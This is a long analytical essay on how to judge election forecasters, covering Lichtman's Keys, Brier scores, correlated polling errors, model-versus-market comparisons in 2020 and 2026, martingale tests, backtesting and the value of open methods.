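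Even that reading makes the prediction more precise than it was. In the History News Network article, Lichtman attached an "asterisk", warning that Trump was so unusual that he might lose anyway, and concluded that either candidate could win. One of the six Keys against the Democrats also rested on a guess that the Libertarian Gary Johnson would get at least 5 percent of the vote. Johnson fell short, and as OR/MS Today's *Keys to the White House* (2020) notes, the original version of the Keys then pointed correctly to Clinton winning the popular vote. Lichtman kept the total at six by counting Bernie Sanders's challenge to Clinton for the nomination, which he had listed as undetermined before the election. Because Lichtman didn't state a probability, his warning can't be scored, and a reader can't tell whether he gave Trump a 55 percent chance of winning or a 90 percent chance.

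The dispute over Lichtman's record matters less for judging his skill than the attention it has received suggests. If 1,000 people called eleven elections by flipping coins, about 33 would get at least nine right, and about six would get at least ten. Either record is better than most guessers could manage, but could still belong to a lucky guesser who became famous because of it.

After the 2024 election, Lichtman admitted that he had been wrong. Scripps News' *Allan Lichtman analyzes where his 'keys to the White House' went wrong* reports that he blamed disinformation and the Democrats' public attacks on Biden, and said that one failure was no reason to change the model. He has a point about the failure, since a method that is right 90 percent of the time has a 69 percent chance of missing at least once in eleven elections. But the 2016 call that made him famous was also only one election,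 so it is weak evidence that the model works.

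## What hundreds of races on one night can show

Presidential elections test a forecaster once every four years, but a congressional election produces hundreds of results in one night. In 2026 FiftyPlusOne forecast 435 House races and 35 Senate races, and two days after the vote it published grades for itself and its rivals. Those 470 results give much less evidence of a forecaster's skill than 470 separate elections would, because most seats are easy to call and errors in the rest tend to be in the same direction.

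### Safe seats

The forecasting site Race to the WH reports in *How the House Forecast Works* that it has called 97.24 percent of House races correctly since 2022, which it ranks second among nine forecasters. A reader with no model could come close by copying published ratings. *Who will win the midterms?* (Stanton, 2026) lists the Cook Political Report's final House ratings for 2026, in which 382 of the 435 seats were safe or likely for one party, 35 leaned to one party and 18 were toss-ups. Copying those ratings and flipping a coin for each toss-up would get about 98 percent of races right if every other seat went as Cook expected.

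In 2026, Cook had only 240 seats in its Democratic and toss-up columns combined, but the Democrats won at least 255, including at least 15 that Cook had rated Republican. The copier would still have called up to 94 percent correctly.

Call the Map, another forecasting site, let readers compete against its own forecast in 2026. According to its *Prediction game results*, the forecast picked 442 of the first 473 winners, or 93 percent, but 31 of the 54 readers who entered outscored it on a points system that also counted margins.

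Safe seats make the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores look tiny, though they don't change which score is better as long as both forecasters cover the same seats. Suppose two forecasters are certain and correct in the 382 seats Cook rates safe or likely, and average 0.15 and 0.20 in the other 53. Over all 435 seats, their scores are 0.018 and 0.024, which both look almost perfect.

A grader who scores only the competitive races has to choose them before the vote. Choosing the races that turned out to be close is unfair to confident forecasters. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 95 percent chance, the race drops out of the sample when the candidate wins easily but stays in when the candidate narrowly wins or loses.

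### Counting the misses of 2016

In 2016 FiveThirtyEight and the Princeton Election Consortium favoured the same candidate in all fifty states, so counting correct calls could not show which forecaster was better. Both were wrong about Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. In *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, Novak instead asked how many states each forecaster should have expected to miss.

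The number of favourites expected to lose is the sum of their chances of losing. A forecaster who gives ten favourites an 80 percent chance each should expect two of them to lose. Over many elections, missing none would suggest too little confidence, and missing five of every ten would suggest too much.

Novak treated the states as independent and found that five misses was the most likely number under FiveThirtyEight's percentages and at the high end of the plausible range under Princeton's. Five misses was a little over three times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's percentages as under Princeton's.

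But Trump won all five of those states, and the polls had underestimated him in each. Shared errors don't change the expected number of misses, but they make the actual number vary much more. The table shows this for ten favourites from the same party, each with an 80 percent chance of winning.

| | Independent errors | The same error everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 2 | 2 |
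| Chance of no misses | 11 percent | 80 percent |
| Chance of five or more misses | 3 percent | 20 percent |

A forecaster with five misses could therefore blame a shared polling error and insist that its percentages were sound. Novak acknowledged that Princeton could make this defence, and that FiveThirtyEight could have made a similar one if it had missed no states.

To allow for correlation between states, Novak compared the national forecasts and got a ratio of 18 to 1 in FiveThirtyEight's favour. That calculation used an 18 percent chance of a Trump win for FiveThirtyEight, but the site's final figure was 28.6 percent, which makes the ratio about 29 to 1. The single national result separated the two forecasters better than a count of fifty state results because the count assumes that the states are independent, and the forecasters disagreed mostly about the error that states share.

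### A model against a market in 2020

Scoring each state's probability uses more information than counting misses. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) scored probabilities for 13 competitive states in 2020, comparing The Economist's model with PredictIt prices on each of the 216 days from April 1 to the day before the election. The prices for the two parties often added up to more than a dollar, so the researchers rescaled them to total a dollar. In Wisconsin, final prices of 70 cents for the Democrats and 33 cents for the Republicans became a 68 percent chance for Joe Biden.

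| Average Brier score in the 13 states | All 216 days | The last day |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist's model | 0.1523 | 0.1339 |
| PredictIt | 0.1539 | 0.1414 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 0.1499 | 0.1228 |

Over the whole period, the model and the market performed almost equally well. The market did better in the spring, especially in April, and the model did better from September onwards. A comparison limited to April would therefore have clearly favored the market, while one limited to November would have clearly favored the model.

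The late result may be partly due to an influx of traders who would have bet on Trump at almost any price. On November 8, the day after the news networks called the election for Biden, prices still implied only an 86 percent chance that he had won Arizona, which he had.

The simple average of the two forecasts beat both of them over the whole period, and on each of the last 26 days. It can't beat both in any one state, because it always lies between them. It can do so across several states because of how squared errors work:

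Score of the average forecast = average of the two scores − (gap between the forecasts ÷ 2)²

The model gave Biden a 78 percent chance of winning Florida and a 67 percent chance of winning North Carolina, but he lost both. The market put his chances too low in Minnesota and New Hampshire, which he won fairly comfortably. The scores imply that the two forecasts typically differed by about 24 percentage points on the last day, enough to put their average well ahead. When two forecasts differ this much and score about equally, their average will always score better than either. If one is much better, it may well beat the average.

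The researchers made 2,808 daily comparisons, but they warned that these covered "just thirteen events". A different result in Wisconsin alone could have reversed the ranking. The model gave Biden a 97 percent chance there, and he won by fewer than 21,000 votes. If he had lost and nothing else had changed, the model's score on the last day would have risen from 0.134 to 0.206 and the market's from 0.141 to 0.169.

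Sethi and colleagues also ran an early version of the profitability test they later used for 2024. A trading program started with $1,000 in each state and adjusted its bets every day at PredictIt's prices, on the assumption that the model's forecasts were correct. Overall, it turned $13,000 into $15,045, a return of 16 percent. It lost 66 percent of its money in Florida and made 57 percent in Wisconsin.

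Almost all the profit came from election night. On the eve of the vote, the program's contracts and cash were worth $13,038, so seven months of trading had earned it $38. It then held bets on Biden in 12 of the 13 states. The researchers calculated that erasing the profit would have taken a different result in only two close states. If Trump had won Wisconsin and Arizona, the program would have lost $187.

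Close states tend to move together, so a margin of two states is less safe than it may seem. Biden's lead was 0.24 points in Georgia, 0.31 in Arizona and 0.62 in Wisconsin. If every state had shifted two-thirds of a point towards Trump, Biden would have lost all three and the profit would have become a loss of $922. The test still improves on a plain score in one way, by rewarding a model for disagreeing with the market early, when the price is good.

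### The final forecasts of 2026

Six years later there were many more forecasters to compare. The next table shows the final chance each one gave of a Democratic majority in each chamber. Focaldata's scores follow from the chances in its *US midterm elections 2026*, and the other scores come from the scorecard Morris published for FiftyPlusOne.

| Forecaster | House | Brier score, House | Senate | Brier score, Senate |
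|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focaldata | 99 percent | 0.0001 | 67 percent | 0.11 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98 percent | 0.0003 | 79 percent | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96 percent | 0.0016 | 82 percent | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5 percent | 0.003 | 76 percent | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94 percent | 0.004 | 75.5 percent | 0.060 |
| The Economist | 93 percent | 0.005 | about 50 percent | about 0.23 |
| Split Ticket | 92 percent | 0.006 | – | – |
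| VoteHub | 89 percent | 0.012 | 52 to 64 percent | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84 percent | 0.026 | 65 percent | about 0.13 |

VoteHub's Senate range is calculated backward from its score. Some figures also vary by a point or two depending on the hour of the forecast. On election morning, *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) put FiftyPlusOne's House figure at 99 percent, and *Nate Silver Drops Final Forecast With Brutal News for Trump* (Palmer, 2026) put Silver's Senate figure at 80 percent.

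The Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took between 255 and 260 House seats. Because they won both chambers, each column ranks the forecasters by the chance they gave the Democrats. A forecaster who had given them a 100 percent chance in both would have come first with perfect scores. The likelihood ratios are also small. The Senate result favours Silver Bulletin over FiftyPlusOne by 1.04 to 1, and over The Economist by about 1.6 to 1.

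The House was also easy to call. Before the result, Fisher (2026) noted in *US midterms 2026* that the Democrats had won the House in nine of the ten midterms held under a Republican president since 1954, all but 2002. A 90 percent forecast based on that record alone would have scored 0.01, better than VoteHub or Decision Desk HQ.

To get a Brier score of 0, a forecaster must be certain about every race and always right, so Morris was wrong to write that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0. If the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate really was 79 percent, a forecaster who said so would score 0.044 when they won and 0.624 when they lost, for an average of 0.166. FiftyPlusOne scored 0.043 because its favourite won, which doesn't show whether 79 percent was the right probability.

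### Seats instead of winners

The forecasters rank differently when judged by how many seats they expected. Decision Desk HQ was the least sure that the Democrats would take the House, but its prediction of 241 Democratic seats was closer to the result than Focaldata's 237 or The Economist's 235. *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (Morris, 2026) gives FiftyPlusOne's middle estimate as about 240.

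Decision Desk HQ and FiftyPlusOne therefore expected nearly the same number of Democratic House seats but differed in how far they thought the result could fall from that estimate. If both forecasts were bell curves, Decision Desk HQ's 84 percent chance of a majority implies a standard deviation of about 24 seats, and FiftyPlusOne's 98 percent chance implies about 11. The Democrats beat both estimates by at least 14 seats. If the final count is 255 seats, the two curves are equally high at that point, meaning both forecasts gave the result about the same probability. If it is 260, Decision Desk HQ's curve is 1.8 times as high. So Decision Desk HQ, which had the worst House score for picking the winner, did at least as well as FiftyPlusOne on the size of the win.

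Focaldata's forecast shows the same conflict. Its 99 percent chance received the best House score in the table, but the result fell outside its 90 percent range of 225 to 251 Democratic seats.

FiftyPlusOne's middle estimate for the Senate was 53 Democratic seats, while Focaldata's average was 51.5 and The Economist predicted 51. FiftyPlusOne's Senate forecast was better than the other two on both measures.

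### Six toss-ups that went the same way

By Morris's count, the 2026 polls missed by about the same amount on average in Senate, House and governor's races, with errors of 3.3, 3.3 and 3.2 points. The average for the year, 3.5 points, was the fourth largest since 1998. The polls did much worse in some of the most-watched Senate races, underestimating the Democrats by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that polling averages had the Republican ahead in a South Carolina Senate race that the Democrat won.

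The six Senate races that Cook rated toss-ups show how this affected forecasts. The chances and expected margins below are from Stanton, and the results from Stevenson's comparison of pollsters.

| State | Decision Desk HQ's chance of a Democratic win | The Economist's middle estimate | Democratic winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 61 percent | Republican by 1 | 4 points |
| Iowa | 47 percent | Republican by 3 | 4 points |
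| Kansas | 51 percent | Republican by 1 | 5 points |
| Maine | 65 percent | Democrat by 4 | 6 points |
| Ohio | 54 percent | Democrat by less than 1 | 5 points |
| Texas | 62 percent | Democrat by less than 1 | 12 points |

The Democrats won all six races. If the races were independent, the chance of that under Decision Desk HQ's forecasts would be 0.61 × 0.47 × 0.51 × 0.65 × 0.54 × 0.62, or about 3 percent. A reader might conclude that Decision Desk HQ underestimated the Democrats' chances.

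The Economist's margins suggest another explanation, that one polling error of ordinary size was enough to decide five of the six races. Adding 3.3 points, the average Senate polling error, to the Democrat's margin in each state puts Democrats ahead in all six, with Iowa the closest, while subtracting 3.3 points leaves them ahead only in Maine.

Forecasters knew this beforehand. On election morning Morris wrote that the Democrats would win 54 Senate seats if the polls erred as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50, one short of a majority, if they erred as they had in recent presidential years. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes both figures.

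The first three rows of the next table use Decision Desk HQ's chances and differ only in how strongly the errors in the six states are correlated. The last row raises every chance to 76 percent and treats the states as independent.

| Chances in each state | Errors | Democrats win all six | Republicans win all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Desk HQ's | Independent | 3 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Decision Desk HQ's | Correlation of 0.5 | 19 percent | 10 percent |
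| Decision Desk HQ's | The same everywhere | 47 percent | 35 percent |
| 76 percent in each | Independent | 19 percent | 0.02 percent |

The second and fourth rows give the Democratic sweep the same probability, so a reader can't tell from one night's sweep which is right. Under one, Decision Desk HQ's chances were fine and a shared error happened to help the Democrats, while under the other, its chances for the Democrats were much too low. Results from many elections would distinguish the two. Republicans should sweep six races like these about once in ten elections if errors are correlated, but about once in 5,000 if the Democrats have an independent 76 percent chance in each race.

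All six results were better for the Democrats than The Economist had expected, which is a reason to reject complete independence between the errors. But the margins can't show whether forecasters should have seen the shared error coming. A modeller may have allowed for errors in both directions and been unlucky, or may have trusted polls with a detectable flaw.

Morris suggested in September that the polls might be underestimating the Democrats because of how pollsters adjusted their samples to be politically representative. Focaldata thought instead that polls had been missing Republicans with little trust in institutions, and that this was a lasting pattern. Morris was right about the direction of the error, but afterwards he mostly blamed turnout for it.

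### How many races is that?

By the formula for the effective number of races, 35 Senate races with a correlation of 0.3 carry as much information as about 3 independent races (35 ÷ (1 + 34 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1). A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme, since two evenly matched races whose polling errors are correlated at 0.5, as in the second row of the table, have winners correlated at about 0.33.

Adding the House races provides little extra information. If the same correlation holds between all the races, all 470 provide as much information as 3.3 independent ones. A dozen competitive Senate races provide as much as 2.8, so leaving out the safe seats also makes little difference.

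The differences between two forecasters' scores can have a correlation below 0.3 across races if each forecaster is more optimistic than the other about the Democrats in some states. But if one is more optimistic almost everywhere, a good night for the Democrats will improve that forecaster's relative score in almost every close race. A race-by-race ranking for 2026 then largely reflects how well each forecaster expected the Democrats to do nationally.

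### Ninety-five winning days

FiftyPlusOne's scorecard also compares its daily forecasts with market prices. From August 1 to Election Day, its forecasts of who would control each chamber beat Kalshi's prices on all 95 days. They beat Polymarket's prices on all 95 days for the Senate and on 93 for the House.

The 95 daily wins are not 95 separate tests, because they all depend on one result. The Democrats won the Senate, and FiftyPlusOne "won" every day because it always gave them a higher chance than the markets did. If the Republicans had kept the Senate, the same forecasts would have lost on all 95 days. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) gave that outcome a 45 percent chance when the model came out on August 3.

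The size of the advantage is a better guide than the number of days. From late May, FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats an average chance of 57 percent in the Senate, compared with 52 percent on Polymarket and 51 on Kalshi. The Democrats' win was 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of 57 percent as under one of 52. Part of this comparison is also retrospective, because readers could not have seen the model's figures for May, June and July, or for the first two of the 95 days, before August 3.

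Morris correctly notes that someone who had bet on FiftyPlusOne's forecasts would have made money. For the chamber forecasts, though, this profit is not separate evidence of accuracy, because every Senate bet would have been on the Democrats.

### The choice of date

The ranking of forecasters can depend on which date's forecasts are graded. On October 3, FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a 72 percent chance of winning the Senate and Silver gave them 71, according to Political Wire's *Forecasters Favor Democrats to Win House and Senate* (2026). A month later, Silver's final forecast was 82 percent and FiftyPlusOne's was 79. Decision Desk HQ went from 54 to 65 percent over the same period. Of the three, FiftyPlusOne would have ranked first on the October forecasts and Silver on the final ones.

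The New York Times followed individual races over the last 90 days of the campaign instead of choosing a single date. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the Times's conclusion that the markets were no more accurate than the forecasting models during most of the campaign. The markets did better near Election Day, and the Times's explanation was that forecasts and polls were out of date by then.

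Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that the Times also ranked FiftyPlusOne first over the whole period. He concedes that the markets were ahead in individual races at the end, though he puts "beat" in quotation marks. He argues that early accuracy matters more because campaigns and investors are still deciding where to put their money. He also argues that the Times left out control of the two chambers. The first argument is reasonable for those readers, but someone who looks at a forecast once, on the night before the vote, should care more about the last few days. Including control of the chambers would add only two results, both of which depend heavily on races the Times had already counted.

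The pattern by date in 2026 is close to the reverse of the one in 2020, when the market was better early and the model was better late. The studies covered different exchanges, models and races, so neither pattern is a reliable guide to 2028. For example, PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2020. Both patterns may also be mostly luck. In 2020 the forecast with smaller errors in a handful of states led early, and in 2026 any early forecast of a strong Democratic year did better in nearly every close race.

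The choice of races can also change the verdict. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) found that markets largely outperformed late polls at identifying the winners of several key races in 2026. Days earlier, The Wall Street Journal had listed elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin in which candidates lost after markets had put their chances as high as 90 percent, according to Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). Neither list is much help in judging calibration. If markets give thirty candidates a 90 percent chance, about three should lose, so a reader needs to know how many of the thirty won.

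### Forecasters as their own judges

Most of these grades come from people with a forecast to promote. On election night, Morris wrote that FiftyPlusOne had been closer to the result than any other forecaster. The next day's scorecard combined six measures and put it second, behind Silver Bulletin. A day after that, the site called itself the most accurate in both chambers on vote share and control, although its own scorecard had Silver Bulletin ahead on control of the Senate.

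The scores may still be correct. Anyone can check most of them with a calculator, and a forecaster who ranks a competitor first has probably not skewed the grading much. Morris also warned that small differences in modelling could have made any of several forecasters look "best". But a forecaster has many ways to come first. If eight forecasters are equally good and a grader tries six unrelated measures, each forecaster has a 55 percent chance of coming first on at least one. Real measures overlap, which lowers that chance, but graders can also vary the date, the chamber and the set of races, which raises it.

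Calculating a Brier score for the expert raters also requires choosing how to turn labels such as "toss-up" into probabilities. Morris and Marriner found that in the midterms from 2010 to 2022, the president's party won only about 40 percent of the seats that Cook rated as toss-ups. Using each rater's past record, they calculated that the final ratings implied an average chance of 76 percent for a Democratic Senate. Taking the labels at face value, with 50 percent for a toss-up and 75 percent for a seat that leans to one party, gave only 62 percent. The same ratings would therefore score 0.058, close to the markets' score, with the first method and 0.144 with the second.

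Outside graders such as the Times remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though they still have to choose races and dates. A forecaster can also limit its own choices in advance. Akashic, a small forecasting site, locked and timestamped its 2026 forecasts before the vote. In *The forecast scorecard*, it also committed to reporting the Brier score, a calibration curve, every missed call and the error in its seat forecast. Akashic can still do badly or get lucky, but it can't pick the most favorable measure after seeing the results.

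## Judging a forecast by how it was made

Ranking competent forecasters by their results could take centuries, but readers can find some faults in a forecast before the election. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) looked for such faults in FiveThirtyEight's and The Economist's forecasts during the 2020 presidential campaign. Gelman and his co-author G. Elliott Morris had helped build The Economist's forecast, so they were examining their own work as well as a competitor's.

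### Do the numbers fit together?

The easiest check is to compare a forecast's vote share with its win probability. On September 1, 2020, The Economist expected Joe Biden to get 54 percent of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and gave him an 87 percent chance of winning. Gelman and colleagues assumed that he needed 51.7 percent of the national vote to win the Electoral College. The formula for a single race then gives Φ((54 − 51.7) ÷ 2), or 87.5 percent, which is consistent with the published probability. FiveThirtyEight expected roughly 53 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives 67 percent. It published 71 percent, and rounding in the vote share is enough to explain the difference.

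The decimals in a win probability are meaningless, because shifting Biden's expected vote share by a tenth of a percentage point, far less than anyone can measure, changes his chance of winning by about one percentage point.

FiveThirtyEight's state figures were less consistent with one another. Its 95 percent range for Biden's share of the Florida vote ran from 42 to 60 percent, although Florida was a swing state where polls had him at 52 percent. The model also gave Trump a 30 percent chance of losing the election if he won California. Only Hawaii and the District of Columbia lean more Democratic than California, according to Gelman and colleagues, so if Trump won California, he would almost certainly win nationally in a landslide.

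In both cases, they suspected that the model's errors were too weakly correlated across states. Weakly correlated errors largely cancel out over 50 states, so the national forecast is too certain unless the modeller makes each state's uncertainty too large. Suppose a modeller wants a national standard deviation of 3 points from 50 states of equal size. If the correlation between states is 0.8, each state needs a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. With a correlation of 0.25, each needs 5.8 points, which makes a state's 95 percent range about 23 points wide.

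Trump was very unlikely to win California, so a model's error about what would happen if he did barely affects the headline forecast. But the same correlations between states also affect the chance that one candidate wins Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin together, which matters a great deal to the forecast. FiveThirtyEight let readers download its simulations, so anyone could look for combinations of results that made no sense.

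The Economist's model had a similar fault. A few weeks after its launch, it gave Biden a 99 percent chance of winning the popular vote. Gelman and Morris agreed that he was clearly ahead but thought 99 percent was too high. They checked the model, found some bugs in the code and raised the correlations between states. The revised model gave him a 98 percent chance, which they accepted.

The check found mistakes, but fixing them hardly changed the forecast. The check also depended on the modellers' own sense of what was plausible, and another expert might have objected to 98 percent too. A forecast can be consistent and still be badly overconfident. A modeller who assumes, as Wang did in 2016, that the polls as a whole will miss by less than a point can publish vote shares and probabilities that agree with each other.

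### How much a forecast should move

If a forecaster gives a candidate a 60 percent chance today but expects to say 70 tomorrow, the forecast should already be 70. Statisticians call a series of forecasts without such predictable changes a martingale:

Today's probability = average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by their chances

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning on the eve of a debate. The forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the debate will go well for the candidate and raise this to 80 percent, and a two-in-three chance that it will go badly and lower it to 50 percent. The forecast is certain to change, but its expected value after the debate is (1/3 × 80) + (2/3 × 50), or 60 percent, so the expected change is zero.

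Unlike a forecast, a poll average doesn't need to allow for expected shifts in opinion. In July 1988, a poll average could correctly report Dukakis's lead, while a forecast should already have allowed for the expected shift to Bush. Expert ratings should allow for such shifts too, but they seem not to. If toss-up seats usually drift towards the party out of power, as FiftyPlusOne found for recent midterms, the raters could allow for that from the start.

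Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader, used the martingale property to criticise election forecasters in a 2018 article in *Quantitative Finance*. He treats a win probability as a price at which the forecaster should be willing to trade. If the probability keeps swinging, a trader can buy when it is low, sell when it is high and profit without knowing anything about politics. So when a lot could still change before the vote, the forecast should stay close to 50 percent.

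A short calculation shows how much swinging is too much. Suppose a candidate starts with a chance p and later reaches a higher chance h. If the forecasts are right, the candidate goes on to win in a proportion h of the campaigns where this happens. Those wins can't outnumber all the candidate's wins, so:

Chance of ever reaching h ≤ p ÷ h

If one candidate's chance of winning falls from 90 to 10 percent, the opponent's rises from 10 to 90 percent, which has at most a 1 in 9 chance of happening.

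| Movement in the win probability | Greatest chance of this if the forecasts are right |
|---|---|
| From 50 percent up to 90 | 56 percent |
| From 90 percent down to 10 | 11 percent |
| From 90 percent down to 10 and back to 90 | 1.2 percent |
| The Economist, Democratic president, 2024: from about 25 percent in July to 56 | 45 percent |
| FiftyPlusOne, Democratic Senate, 2026: from 55 percent in August to 79 | 70 percent |

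Neither of the two real movements is suspicious. A good forecaster's probability could also fall from 90 to 10 percent once, but a forecaster whose probabilities regularly swing that much is claiming too much certainty. In *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, Gelman and his co-authors listed such a swing as a possible failure of their own model.

A forecast can also move too much through many small changes. Gelman and colleagues cite the economists Augenblick and Rabin, who showed that movement in a forecast should on average match the reduction in uncertainty. For a forecast that starts at 50 percent, the squared daily changes should add up to 0.25 on average, including the final jump to 0 or 100 percent when the result is known. A forecast that moves 5 percentage points every day for 100 days reaches that total before election night (100 × 0.05²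 = 0.25).

Gelman and colleagues accept the principle but add that a big event can still move a good forecast a long way, as long as the forecaster gave such events a suitable probability beforehand. They also admit that neither 2020 forecast was a true martingale. The Economist's model, for example, used current economic conditions without allowing for how they might change by November. Allowing for those changes would probably have made it less confident of a Biden win early in the campaign.

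How close a summer forecast should be to 50 percent depends on how far opinion can still shift, and forecasters disagree about that. This was one reason The Economist and FiveThirtyEight gave Trump such different chances in July 2024. In *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), Gelman explained that FiveThirtyEight allowed for swings as large as the one in 1988. The Economist and Silver assumed opinion would move as little as it had in recent elections. Silver argued that in such a polarised country, few voters can still be won over. Either assumption can produce a proper martingale, so the test can't show which is right.

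A steady forecast can also be wrong all along. Someone who gives a candidate a 50 percent chance every day passes a stability test without reading any polls, and polls that share the same error all summer will produce a very stable forecast. *A Presidential/downticket prediction challenge* (Wang, 2012) lists stability as one mark of a good prediction because it gives people time to plan. Wang's range for Barack Obama's electoral votes barely moved, from 285–339 in August to 287–327 in late October. Obama won 332, inside the August range and just outside the October one. Wang intended these ranges to contain the result only two-thirds of the time, so one miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad, but its stability hadn't made the later range more accurate.

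Checking how a forecast moved requires the figures that readers saw at the time. The chart in Call the Map's *House forecast* (2026) starts on August 1, but according to a note under it, the site reconstructed the figures up to October 5 with its current model. Those figures show how the current model would have moved, so they can't be used to check how a published forecast moved.

### Tests on past elections

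Modellers can also backtest a model by running it on old elections and comparing its forecasts with the results. Backtesting is good at finding forecast ranges that are too narrow. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, tested the model that political scientists had long used for House elections against their own new model. The forecasts covered 10,778 district races between 1954 and 2020.

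| Test | Misses expected from a correct model | Standard model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| District results outside the 99.99 percent range | about 1 | 61 | 1 |
| Vote in the median House seat outside the 95 percent range, 27 elections | 1.4 | 20 | 0 |

The standard model assumes a bell curve, which gives big local surprises almost no probability. In 2006, for example, the Republican leader Tom DeLay resigned from a Texas seat that he usually won by 35 points or more. The party had missed the deadline to put another candidate on the ballot, and a Democrat beat the Republican write-in candidate by 8 points. The new model uses a fat-tailed curve, which makes events like this more probable.

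The standard model also treats districts as independent, while the new one adds a national swing that affects them all. The new model's ranges are about 1.4 times as wide for a single district, but about five times as wide for totals such as the vote in the median seat. They don't seem too wide, since a perfectly calibrated model's 95 percent ranges have a 25 percent chance of containing the results of all 27 elections (0.95²⁷).

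Ebanks, at the time a doctoral student at Caltech, later turned the model into a public forecast of the 2026 midterms with Katz, also of Caltech, and King, of Harvard. *ElectIt* publishes an unusually full error history alongside the forecast. For past elections, it compares expected with actual seats in both chambers and counts how many results fell within the 95 percent ranges and how many races were called wrong. It also gives the CRPS for individual races and shows the model's best and worst years.

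The site does this for three versions of the forecast. The simplest uses no polls, another adds national polls on which party people want in Congress, and the fullest adds state and district polls. Readers can see whether the polls made the forecast better or worse in each year. The site tests the model one election ahead, so a forecast for an old election doesn't depend on later results.

Ebanks and colleagues kept each election's results out of the calculations used to predict it, but they designed the model after studying many of the same elections. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024), the paper that replaced their 2023 one, reports that they tried other features and left out those that were unnecessary or harmful. This is sensible, but it can make a model look better on past elections than it will on new ones. The effect should be small for surprises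 in individual districts, because the data include more than 10,000 races, but it could be larger for national swings, because the data cover only 28 elections.

Presidential models are at much greater risk of overfitting. In 2012 two political scientists in Colorado predicted that Mitt Romney would win more than 330 electoral votes, according to Wang. He won 206. A reader of Wang's site complained that they had fiddled with the model until it matched past elections. Whether or not the complaint was fair, someone who keeps trying formulas can easily find one that fits the past. If a modeller tests 1,000 formulas no better than coin flips on ten elections, about one of them should pick every winner.

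A fair backtest uses only information available before each election and includes the failures. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* tests an adjustment for pollsters' past errors in this way, using data from 2004 and 2008 for its 2012 forecast. In the swing states, the adjusted model was about as accurate as the original in 2012 and 2016 and much better in 2020, but it did particularly badly for 2014. Testing it only on 2020 would have made the adjustment look like a clear improvement.

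There are also too few elections to test rare events properly. In *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*, Gelman checked The Economist's model against 150 past state results. Three were so extreme that the model gave each about a 1 in 6,000 chance. If the model were right, even one result that extreme would appear in only about 1 in 40 such tests. A fat-tailed curve fitted slightly better, but Gelman said he would not choose a model from these graphs alone because they covered so few elections.

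Backtesting also didn't catch all the faults in The Economist's model. Its builders had already tested it on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections when the 99 percent figure led them to the bugs.

### Open methods and other criteria

Publishing the data and code lets other people find such mistakes, and publishing the forecast in advance stops anyone from quietly improving it later. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) posted its predictions on the eve of the 2018 midterms. It later turned out that the data gave the Republican in a Maine poll 37 percent instead of 42, included a wrongly copied Rhode Island poll and left out the only Senate poll from Washington state. The paper corrects the forecasts but also prints the originals, so readers can still score the predictions made before the vote.

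*How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch* (Ebanks, 2026) describes how Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote all the code for the ElectIt site from written instructions. On the morning of October 2, a first draft gave the Democrats a 33 percent chance of winning the House because it was running on made-up test data. About half an hour later, with the real inputs, the figure was 87 percent. Nobody published the 33 percent as a forecast, but a polished map would have looked equally convincing with either number, so there is good reason to want the inputs as well as the map.

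Gelman and colleagues think full publication of the code is the most transparent approach, but that a detailed description can be enough for outsiders to discuss a model. For a presidential forecast, Gelman and colleagues list six ingredients that the description should cover:

- a fundamentals forecast of the national vote
- how each state usually votes compared with the country, and how that might change
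- national polls
- state polls
- the errors that polls can make
- how opinion may change during the campaign

If one is missing, the forecaster has still made an assumption about it without stating it.

Forecasters in 2026 differed in how much they disclosed. FiftyPlusOne published a long account of its model. Silver Bulletin gave its exact forecasts only to paying subscribers, so Call the Map's *Every forecast, side by side* (2026) could list Silver Bulletin's margins and seat counts only as whole numbers.

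A forecaster can also say in advance how the model might fail. In early July 2024, *Grappling with uncertainty* warned that The Economist's model did not allow for a party replacing its candidate and implicitly assumed that any replacement would do about as well. When Biden withdrew later that month, readers of the warning knew which part of the forecast to question.

Openness doesn't make a forecast accurate. Wang explained the Princeton calculation in public before the 2016 election, and it was still badly overconfident.

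The political scientists Michael Lewis-Beck and James Campbell have proposed broader standards for judging forecasting models. Lewis-Beck's are accuracy, lead time, parsimony (using few ingredients) and reproducibility. Reproducibility requires openness, and a model with few ingredients is less likely to fit past results by accident. These standards can conflict. A June forecast is more useful for planning than a November one but usually less accurate.

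It is also hard to judge from one election how early a method can predict the result. Wang recorded what four sites showed for Obama on July 14, 2012: 297 electoral votes at Electoral-vote.com, 302.5 at FiveThirtyEight, 312 at Princeton and 332 at RealClearPolitics. RealClearPolitics had the exact result almost four months early, but one correct forecast doesn't show that its method was the best.

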